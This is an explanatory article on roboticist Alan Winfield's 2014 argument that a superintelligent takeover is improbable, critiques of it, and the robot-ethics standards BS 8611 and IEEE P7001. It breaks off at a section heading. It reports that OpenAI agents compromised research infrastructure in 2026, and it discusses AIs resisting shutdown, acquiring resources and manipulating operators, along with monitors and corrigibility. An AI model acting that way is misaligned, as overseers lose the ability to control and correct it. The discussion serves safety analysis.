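# Alan Winfield on superintelligence risk and robot-ethics standards

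## Who is Alan Winfield, and what was he arguing against in 2014?

Alan Winfield (born 1956) is a British engineer and roboticist, Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Outside the laboratory, he is known for arguing in 2014, on his blog and in the *Guardian*, that a takeover by superintelligent machines is improbable, and for helping to write some of the earliest standards on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He discussed the standards work again in *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), a podcast from the robotics news site Robohub.

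Winfield came to robotics from electronics. His doctorate at the University of Hull, finished in 1984, was on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. He then left a lectureship to co-found a computer company. At the start of the 1990s he moved to Bristol, where he, Chris Melhuish, Owen Holland and Tony Pipe set up the laboratory that became the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2005. Much of his research was on swarm robotics, in which groups of simple robots coordinate through local rules, with no robot in charge. Between 2007 and 2011 he also ran a project on artificial culture, which used robots that imitate one another to study how behaviours spread and change. According to *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, a University of the West of England case study of his influence, that project led to the idea of a robot that runs an internal simulation of itself, its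 neighbours and its surroundings.

Winfield's interest in ethics grew out of public engagement. From 2006 he worked on Walking with Robots, a project that introduced robotics to the public, and in 2009 he won a media fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder. That year, he recalled in a debate statement, Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), a journalist phoned to ask whether he was surprised that AI researchers were meeting to discuss robot ethics. He was not, and the two agreed that the story was rather dull. The Sunday paper ran it under the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days explaining on the radio that the scientists had no such fear.

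In September 2010 he joined about 25 people in a New Forest hotel for a workshop on robots and society, which the EPSRC ran with the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The company included lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and art historians as well as roboticists. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics came up, inevitably. Winfield (2010), in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, admitted that he had always thought them worthless, since Asimov invented them to make stories work. The group wrote five principles of its own, which Winfield, in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, lists in short form:

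- Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, unless national security calls for it.
- Responsibility lies with people and never with the robot, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with basic rights, privacy among them.
- Robots are products, and their makers should assure their safety and security.
- Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users; a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
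- Every robot should have a person who is legally responsible for it.

When the principles appeared in 2011, Winfield (2011) presented them as "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists".

### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Robot ethics, in this sense, is ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that use ethical rules to choose their own actions. Suppose a robot helps an elderly man at home. Whether its maker may design it to feign affection for him is a question in robot ethics. Whether the robot can work out, unprompted, that it should stop washing up because he is about to trip is a question in machine ethics. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, calls the two fields sides of the same coin, but considers robot ethics much more urgent. Driverless cars and smart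 toys are developing fast, while machine ethics is still basic research by a small group of scholars.

He has worked in both. In a popular introduction to robotics he had written that robots cannot be ethical. By November 2013, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he had "completely changed" his mind, and he thanked a long-term collaborator, Michael Fisher, for doggedly arguing him round. (His 2025 talk puts the change in 2014, but the earlier text settles the date.)

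The resulting robot runs a robot simulator, an ordinary research tool, on board. Every half second, the program loops through about 30 possible next actions. For each one, it predicts what would happen to the robot and to any person nearby, and scores the result from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). The robot uses these scores to choose its action, and may give up a safe path of its own to keep a person out of danger. In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and a marked danger zone stood in for a hole in the ground. The ethical robot intercepted the stand-in on every run. Winfield's team then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. On many runs the robot wavered between them, because the program could reverse its choice every half second. On one run, both stand-ins entered the hole even though the robot could easily have reached one of them.

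Winfield (2014) described this machine in July 2014 as an artificial "Popperian creature", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an animal that tries out actions in an inner model before it risks them in the world. He was building robots that anticipate harm and act on a moral rule in the same summer that he set out to calm fears of superintelligence, so his scepticism did not rest on a belief that machines can never do such things. He also did not expect an ethical robot to relieve its makers of responsibility. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, argue that such machines would probably need more human oversight than ordinary ones because of the possible consequences of a wrong ethical choice.

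### The singularity hypothesis

The idea Winfield opposed in 2014 dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named the idea the technological singularity, which he described as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (quoted in *anticipating the singularity*, 2008). Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

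In a later book chapter, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield identifies two claims in the hypothesis. The first is that an AI as smart as a human will rapidly re-invent itself as something smarter, and keep doing so until the cleverest people cannot understand how it works. The second is that from then on humanity's future will be unpredictable and in some sense out of control. Someone could accept the self-improvement but deny the loss of control, or expect it to come so slowly that people have time to respond.

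Winfield uses "human-equivalent AI" to mean an AI or robot with the general competence of an adult human. He treats it as the same thing as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and contrasts it with "narrow" systems such as chess programs, which may beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. He grants that the definition leaves open which competences count and which human is the standard. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human across almost all kinds of thinking. The intelligence explosion is the supposed process that would lead from human-equivalent AI to superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of human prospects.

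In February 2008, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil told a scientific conference that machines would match human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, by 2029. Carr (2008) treated this as a joke in a newspaper column, *You think robots are taking over?*, and supposed that Kurzweil was pitching for research grants. In 2014, when Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, an interview in the *Observer* repeated the prediction, and a spate of headlines followed.

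Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the more careful case in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. He did not depend on a date. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports in a review of the book, Bostrom thought that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and might come much sooner or much later. What happens next depends, in his account, on a ratio:

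growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point the AI may contribute more of that effort than its developers do. If recalcitrance has not risen to match, improvement speeds up, and one project might get so far ahead of the others that its AI could achieve its goals on a global scale.

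Bostrom's argument that such an AI could be dangerous combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could devote itself to counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals require many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An AI with a badly chosen goal and the ability to pursue it could therefore threaten people without malice. For this reason, Bostrom thought catastrophe was the default outcome unless designers took great care.

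Others also doubted parts of this. Brundage, who admired the book, collects several early objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence covers many separate mental skills, so it can't be improved in one place and no single project could plausibly outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, measured by funding, reliably speeds up technical progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested at the time that growing complexity might one day stop machines from becoming more intelligent, and that human intelligence may face the same limit. But Brundage also criticized newspaper pieces that tried to debunk the worry by pointing to the limits of current AI. Bostrom claimed that making such systems safe is hard enough to justify starting decades ahead, and listing what machines cannot yet do does not refute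 that claim. It is fair to ask whether Brundage's complaint also applies to Winfield, who began in 2014 by disputing a predicted date.

### The writings of 2014

Winfield answered the Kurzweil headlines on 28 February in a blog post titled *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He wrote that he respected Kurzweil as an inventor but thought him "profoundly wrong", chiefly because nobody yet had the theories of intelligence, learning and development needed to build such robots. He had expressed similar doubts in *The Rights of Robot* (Winfield, 2007), where he judged robots to be roughly at the level of insects and their chance of having human rights within 20 to 50 years to be negligible. He also mentioned having written about "wild predictions of human level AI" a year earlier.

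In his post of 19 July, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (2014), Winfield argued against a different opponent, the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if artificial evolution ever produced an AI, people could soon improve the evolutionary method and produce something better than human. Winfield replied that the energy required would probably be prohibitive. The post introduced a short conference paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, which he began by estimating how much energy nature had used to evolve humans. He had first asked himself that question around January, before the Kurzweil headlines. Bostrom is mentioned only in the comments, where Winfield thanked a reader for a reference and said he was now reading "Nick Bostrom's paper".

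The *Guardian* essay followed in August. Winfield showed it on a slide in June 2025, during a talk at a science café in Swindon called *AI and why we should all be worried*, and told the audience that it dated from a time when the singularity was people's main worry. He then described two camps that take the idea seriously. Techno-utopians, whom he described as wealthy middle-aged men, hope that a benevolent super-AI will make them immortal. Doomsayers expect a superintelligence to end civilisation, by malice or by accident, and he placed their fear in a tradition that runs from the Golem and Frankenstein's monster to Skynet. He had already described both camps in almost the same words in his book chapter. This is an opponent's description, and it leaves out Bostrom's ratio and two theses, but it does show that Winfield saw the debate as a quarrel between believers that drew on an old story.

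### Principles, standards and regulations

Winfield was working on robot-ethics standards before he dismissed the distant danger of superintelligence in his 2014 *Guardian* essay. The British Standards Institution invited him to join a working group on robot ethics in 2011, and his university credits the five principles with prompting the group's formation. The group's draft was out for public consultation in January 2016, when he gave an interview for Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. The institution published it that April as BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson (2016), a co-author of the principles who sat in on two or three of the group's meetings, gives Winfield much of the credit for keeping the principles in the public mind and so turning them into policy. His work for the IEEE, the international engineering body, began after the essay, in 2016, and led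 to the transparency standard drafted as P7001.

An ethical principle states what ought to be the case. One example is that "Robots are products" and should be safe. An engineer could agree with this and still not know what to do. A standard turns the principle into requirements that an assessor can check, or guidance on how to find and reduce a risk. ISO 13482, for instance, sets out safety requirements for personal care robots. In his 2019 article *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Winfield argues that every standard embodies some principle, even if only the value of cooperation, and reserves the name "explicit ethical standard" for one that addresses clearly stated ethical concerns.

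Most standards are voluntary. No law requires a manufacturer to use the WiFi standard, though a firm that ignored it would find few customers. Regulation can make compliance mandatory, for example when an authority refuses to license a system until its maker shows that it meets a standard. Winfield and Jirotka describe a sequence in which ethics leads to standards and standards lead to regulation, though they acknowledge that this simplifies a process with many intervening factors.

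A voluntary standard can gain force without a new law. Governments can require compliance from anyone who wants a public contract, and the requirement then passes down the supply chain. In his article, Winfield also mentions ethically minded customers and the codes of professional bodies, whose members may press their employers to adopt a standard. These pressures are weaker, since a firm can ignore both and still sell its product. In the 2017 debate he called for stronger oversight of driverless cars, through an equivalent of the Civil Aviation Authority with its own accident investigation branch. He argued that people trust airliners because a strict regulator oversees them and investigators find out why they crash.

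## Why did he think a machine takeover improbable?

Winfield made his case most fully in the book chapter on simulation and energy costs, which came out in April 2019. It is a personal essay and did not go through peer review. He argues there that superintelligence endangers humanity only if five things happen in sequence:

1. People build a human-equivalent AI.
2. That AI gains a full understanding of how it works.
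3. It succeeds in improving itself and produces a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield accepts that if all five happen, "we may well have a problem", but he considers that outcome improbable, though possible. He says each "if" needs detailed consideration, yet he examines in detail only whether people could build such an AI, whether it could understand itself and whether it could improve itself. He gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would leave resources alone, or that people would manage to switch it off.

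### Building a human-equivalent AI

Winfield's reasons for expecting human-equivalent AI to be very hard to build come almost unchanged from his February 2014 blog post against Kurzweil. He wrote that intelligence is not one thing that a creature has more or less of. People combine logical intelligence with emotional intelligence and a sense of what others believe and intend. Human intelligence also depends on having a body, and engineers do not know how to design a body and a mind together, as evolution did. An adult's competence then takes years of growth and nurture. Faster computers would not supply any of this, just as 150,000 tons of marble do not make a cathedral without a design and people who know how to build it. A human-equivalent AI would also have to carry what it learned from one problem to a completely different one. For example, a toddler who has learned to stack wooden blocks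 will also bang them together for the noise, or stand on them to reach a bookshelf.

Winfield conceded that a robot would not need to be conscious to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he expected no shortcut to building it. In the comments under the 2014 post, he told a reader that there would be "no silver bullet that cracks AGI".

Chalmers had already answered part of this in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that someone who doubts that intelligence is a single thing can still expect an intelligence explosion. It takes only one ability that lets a system create systems with more of that ability, provided that other abilities people care about tend to rise with it. His example was programming. A program that writes better programs doesn't obviously need a body, and since developers can copy a trained program, it would need an upbringing only once.

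Winfield's reasons also bear more on when superintelligence might arrive than on how dangerous it would be. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half and thought the singularity deserved serious attention. Winfield's chapter extends his forecast from 2029 to 2039 and 2049, but even if he were right about all three dates, the risk would only come later.

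The cathedral comparison is harder to answer because it rests on the assumption that someone must understand a design before anyone can build it. Winfield himself said that artificial evolution might find the design without that understanding.

### The energy bill for artificial evolution

In artificial evolution, a computer generates a population of simulated creatures, tests how well each performs, and breeds the next generation from the best. Nobody has to understand why the winners work. Winfield thought that the energy cost ruled this out, and his 2014 conference paper gives a simple formula for it:

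E = gpe

Here E is the total energy, g the number of generations, p the number of creatures in each generation, and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

Winfield began with an ordinary robotics experiment, which evolves a controller of perhaps 100 artificial neurons, roughly comparable to the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. A desktop computer might test 100 candidates in each of 1,000 generations in about ten hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules. The human brain has some 85 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Winfield therefore guessed that the energy needed to test each candidate would be 10 billion to a trillion times greater for a creature as complex as a human, and probably more, since complex creatures take longer to test.

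He estimated that one such creature would take about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Evolution needs many creatures, many generations and several species evolving together, and most attempts would fail and have to start again. Winfield multiplied his estimate by a million to allow for this, a factor he called very optimistic, and got 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the process would take as much energy as the world uses in nearly 200 years at that rate.

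One step in this estimate looks wrong. The 100,000 tests used 9,000 kilojoules in total, so a single worm-scale test uses about 90 joules. Scaling that up by even a trillion gives roughly 0.0001 exajoules, a thousandth of Winfield's figure. Multiplying the energy for the whole experiment by 10 billion gives his 0.1 exajoules, so he seems to have counted the generations and populations twice. Using the lower figure reduces the total to about two months of the 2010 supply. However, a factor of a million is very small. The worm-scale experiment alone needed 100,000 tests, which leaves a factor of only ten for larger populations, extra species and failed attempts. The estimate could therefore be far too high or far too low, and Winfield himself described the scaling rule behind it as "almost certainly a gross oversimplification".

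His verdict on evolution may hold up against estimates of the computation involved. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* discusses a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated that evolution performed around 10<sup>41</sup> operations, counting only the activity of nervous systems. The post argues that natural selection also works through bodies and their surroundings, and that simulating those at the level of molecules would take about 10<sup>70</sup> operations. That would put the evolutionary route out of reach of present-day computing. But the post treats this figure as an upper bound on the computation required and does not conclude that human-level AI is impossible, since building it does not require repeating evolution.

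The main problem with Winfield's estimate as an argument against a takeover is that it covers only one route, evolution. Just before the remark about evolution that Winfield set out to rebut, Chalmers makes the same claim for direct programming and for machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself in response to data. Developers of today's leading models took the machine-learning route. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that they train a model on a significant share of all the text on the internet, so it starts from what people have already written.

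The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 0.0011 exajoules, and Winfield's total is some 90 million times as much. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by the developer, xAI. It also leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned models, which according to Ostrovsky use many times as much computing power as the final training run. Correcting for either would not change the figure by anywhere near a factor of 90 million. If trends continue, a training run might draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which would come to about 0.3 exajoules over a whole year. Grok 4 is not a human-equivalent AI, so its energy use can't establish how much energy such an AI would need, but it does show that developers can make large advances without using as much energy as evolution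 did.

AI hardware has also become more energy-efficient since 2014. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. If that rate had held for the twelve years since Winfield's paper, his figure of 100,000 exajoules would have fallen to about 1,800, which is still more than three years of the 2010 supply.

Stiefel and Coggan later made a broader energy argument, which does not depend on evolution, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). They used a detailed computer simulation of mouse brain tissue to estimate that computers are about 27 trillion times less efficient than brains. On that basis, a machine three times as capable as one human brain would need roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. The calculation assumes that a machine can match a brain only by doing the same amount of computation, and they explicitly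 rule out shortcuts. An example in Winfield's own chapter is evidence against that assumption. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without simulating a brain, though Winfield estimates that it used 50,000 times the roughly 170 Calories that Sedol burned in a two-hour match.

### Could the AI improve itself?

Winfield argued that even if people built a human-equivalent AI, being as clever as most humans would not enable it to redesign itself. It would need all the knowledge of its designers, probably a whole team, and some insight that they had all missed. He called this "not impossible but surely very unlikely".

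This is a higher standard than engineers set for themselves. A team can improve a system it does not fully understand by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Chalmers requires only that people make the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible because, as he points out, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron is not extendible either, since a more exact copy would be no more intelligent. But building a learning program probably is, because its developers can improve the learning method or extend the training.

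There is now some direct evidence from a company that uses AI to do AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff's AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. The company judged that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

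These agents all contributed without knowing everything a design team knows, so full self-understanding looks unnecessary. But they are not improving themselves without help. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

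Winfield's other objection was that each gain in intelligence would take more effort than the last, which would slow the process. He presented this as the more logical assumption and gave no evidence for it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a numerical example: if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, a system can improve forever without exceeding double its original intelligence. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Such a system would level off about 21% above its starting point.

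But gains can shrink without running into a limit. If the steps are a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the original intelligence, and so on, each is smaller than the last, yet their sum grows without bound. Progress also depends on how fast the improver improves. In terms of Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance, Winfield argues that recalcitrance rises, but he doesn't discuss the optimisation power that an improving AI would add. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind, but doubted that they would stop the process. He argued that small differences in ability between designers can make a large difference to what they design. His example was Turing, who helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

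The record outside AI favours Winfield. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Progress has continued because the world keeps adding researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same research to argue that AI could add researchers much faster. In its model, each advance makes the next one harder, but a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort produces as much progress as more than 300 years at the ordinary pace.

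*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that if AI models were already automating their own improvement, each advance should require less effort, whereas the leading laboratories have had to spend more and more. That fairly describes the trend up to 2025, but rising spending is weak evidence about returns, because companies also spend more when an investment is paying off.

A better test is how strong the feedback would have to be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without more human labour or computing power. In their model, this happens when a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth gradually dies away, even though every new model helps to build the next. They express this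 threshold in measurable terms as a gain in AI research productivity of at least 15% for each one-unit rise on an index of AI capabilities. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents is 9%.

So Winfield's brake appears to be holding for now, but it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also describe how acceleration could stall even after crossing the threshold, if human judgement, computing power or data ran short.

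### Resources and the off switch

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis bears on the two conditions that Winfield did not defend. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence will tend to consume resources and avoid being switched off, unless its designers have prevented this.

In 1951 Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", as Wilks (2019) recalls in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. For that to work, people have to notice the danger in time, still be able to cut the power, and be willing to do so. All three conditions held at OpenAI in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But people could still stop these systems, and they might not be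 able to stop a superintelligence. OpenAI's willingness to halt work was also limited. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to other models.

People can also stop much earlier than Winfield's sequence suggests. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was motivation, since people, or the AIs themselves, might decide not to build anything more intelligent or might prevent others from doing so. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

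### How improbable is the chain?

Winfield attached no probabilities to his five conditions, and the chance that all of them hold depends on how likely each one is, not only on how many there are. If, for illustration, the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is 59%.

The length of the list is also partly a choice. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's version into three events: computers reach human intelligence, they rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the world changes beyond recognition. If each event has a probability of 0.5, the probability of all three is 12.5%. Splitting a story into more steps should not make it less likely, so anyone who adds a step has to raise the probabilities of the others to compensate.

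Winfield's conditions are also not independent. An AI that fully understood how it worked would be much more likely to succeed in improving itself. A superintelligence would be harder to switch off than an ordinary program, especially if it had already gathered resources. The correct calculation therefore uses the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, again for illustration, that building the AI and its self-understanding each have a probability of 0.5, self-improvement then has a probability of 0.9, and the last two conditions have 0.8 each. The result is about 14%, more than four times the figure when all five are set at 0.5. Dependence can also lower the risk, if an alarming early step frightens people into taking more care.

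A takeover does not need all five conditions in Winfield's chain. The OpenAI evidence suggests that an AI can help build a better one without fully understanding itself. It might not have to be human-equivalent first either, since Chalmers notes that a system well below human level could start the process if it were good at improving itself. People could even build the superintelligence themselves. Winfield's chain is one route to disaster, so the overall risk is at least as high as the chain's probability. To show that a takeover is improbable, he would have to show that the other routes are improbable too.

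### Privileging the hypothesis

Winfield thought that worrying about superintelligence was a mistake in reasoning. He called it "the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility for serious consideration before there is enough evidence to prefer it to countless others. He also warned that it wastes attention needed for climate change, inequality and bioterrorism.

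Winfield compared human-equivalent AI with faster-than-light travel to show how little support he saw for the hypothesis. He wrote that the gulf between narrow AI and AGI is as wide as the one between current spaceflight and a practical faster-than-light ship. It may be wider, because physicists have proposed drives consistent with general relativity, whereas nobody has a theory of general intelligence. But human-level intelligence already exists in eight billion people, while nobody has seen anything travel faster than light, and evolution produced that intelligence without a theory. The comparison works only if engineers need a theory first, as he claimed in his cathedral argument.

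The charge of privileging the hypothesis is somewhat convincing against Kurzweil's predictions of specific dates, but less so against Chalmers and Bostrom, who gave arguments for singling out this possibility. Anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to find a fault in those arguments, as Winfield tried to do with his argument about what would slow self-improvement.

Chalmers held that "even a small chance" of a singularity would make it worth thinking about what form it might take and whether people could influence the outcome. As with insurance, an improbable danger can deserve work alongside more probable ones if the harm would be large enough. A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. But the probability needs some support, and there has to be something useful to do about the danger now. Otherwise, any sufficiently horrible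 story would deserve attention, however flimsy it was.

In practice Winfield accepted much of this. He wrote that people should be "a little worried", or preferably cautious and prepared, but not obsessed with the risk. He also argued that robotics and AI research might need ethical approval, as research on human subjects does.

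## What do the standards he helped write require?

The earliest standard, BS 8611, strictly speaking requires nothing, because it is a guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI) to assessing a robot's ethical risks. Winfield considers it almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. The later IEEE standard on transparency does set requirements, but each manufacturer decides how many to meet.

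### Ethical risk assessment

Engineers have long assessed the risks of machinery and medical devices by listing the hazards, judging how likely and serious the resulting harm would be, and deciding how to reduce the risk. BS 8611 keeps this procedure but widens the meaning of harm to "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". It lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. For each hazard, the guide suggests ways to reduce the risk and to check that those measures work.

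*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear has cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on a remote server, and a child-minder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. One hazard is that a child cannot tell which mode the bear is in. She may confide a secret while her parents are listening, or tell the bear something she wants them to know when they are not. Winfield and Winkle rate this risk as high. They propose announcing when child-minder mode starts and using the parents' own voices in that mode, so that the bear's synthetic voice always means it is acting alone.

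The same function creates a second hazard, since parents may come to rely on the bear to look after the child. Winfield and Winkle thought this hazard was serious enough that the designers should remove the function. An ethical risk assessment can therefore change a product's design as well as its manual.

The result of an assessment depends heavily on who carries it out. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust. They want design teams to consult a wide range of users, with help from psychologists or social scientists, and to repeat the assessment over the product's life. They also identify hazards that BS 8611 left out, including weak security and the lack of a data log.

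Another weakness of their ratings is that each risk gets a single grade for likelihood, so tripping over the bear and a battery fire are both rated medium. Severity comes up only in the discussion, as with the child-minder function. That may be good enough for a toy, but it is a poor way to rank a harm that is very unlikely and very large.

BSI withdrew the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), on 27 March 2023 and replaced it with a revised edition. According to BSI (2023), the revision updated one table and two clauses to make ethical risks easier for users to identify. The other changes were editorial.

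### Ethically Aligned Design

In April 2016 the IEEE Standards Association, the body behind the WiFi standard, launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Most earlier efforts had been national. In a blog post titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016) wrote that he "jumped at the chance" to take part. The initiative's first publication, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (IEEE, 2016), came out that December as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred people had worked on it in separate committees, each with its own section.

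One section deals with the safety of AGI and superintelligence. It cites Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and so takes up the two conditions that Winfield left unexamined. The section recommends, among other things, that developers should:

- build in safety from the start, because adding it later may be difficult;
- make systems "corrigible", meaning that they accept shutdown and modification and do not resist the people carrying them out;
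- treat monitors, tripwires and sealed test environments as back-ups, since a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators is unsafe even if something currently stops it;
- set up review boards of impartial experts, with a special review if a system starts to improve itself rapidly or fails to be corrigible.

The first recommendation comes with an example from programming. The designers of the C language chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text. Their choice left programs open to a kind of attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later.

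A committee of six, which did not include Winfield, wrote this section. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI. The other members were Paul Christiano, Carrick Flynn, Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy. Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles with the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield. He also co-chaired the standards committee and sat on the committee on building values into machines. His part in the document is therefore not evidence that he agreed with its pages on superintelligence, but he worked alongside people who took the danger seriously. Two members of his principles committee came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Bourgon sat with him on the values committee.

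The 2019 First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* omits three chapters, including those on AGI and autonomous weapons. It says they were missing "for timing reasons" and might appear later. Winfield was on the executive committee by then, but this explanation does not suggest that he or anyone else had wanted the AGI chapter dropped.

His own committee's work led more directly to a standard. The committee asked how to ensure that autonomous systems are transparent, and recommended a new standard on the subject. IEEE started P7001 in response, and Winfield chaired the working group.

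### Who needs to know what

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard that IEEE published shortly afterwards as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft applies to any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. That includes driverless cars, care robots, drones and toys, as well as software such as chatbots, facial recognition and programs that recommend loans. It applies whether programmers wrote the system's rules or the system learned them from data.

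In the standard, transparency is the degree to which one can find out how and why a system behaved as it did. Formally, it is a transfer of information from the system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form the recipient can understand. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

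A care robot's elderly owner and the engineer who repairs it need to know different things, so the standard deals separately with five groups:

- **Users** need to understand what the system is doing and to predict what it will do next.
- **The general public**, including bystanders, need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the makers tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and details of the training data.
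- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened before and during an accident.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on what the other groups receive, and also need evidence of how the company manages quality and ethics.

Each group has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. Nobody can measure transparency with an instrument, as one can measure energy use, so the working group wrote each level as a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent. In shortened form, the draft's levels for robots are as follows for two of the groups:

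| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and signals to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions |
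| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a company may supply the simulation without the manual. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the time already had or could easily add. It made the higher levels progressively harder, and some depended on research still under way.

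A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot that came with an adequate manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that just stating that a system complies would be misleading, and want companies to report the level for every group. The standard does not set the right level for each kind of product. An ethical risk assessment should determine that, and Winfield and colleagues recommend the method in BS 8611.

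### A cleaning robot for hospitals

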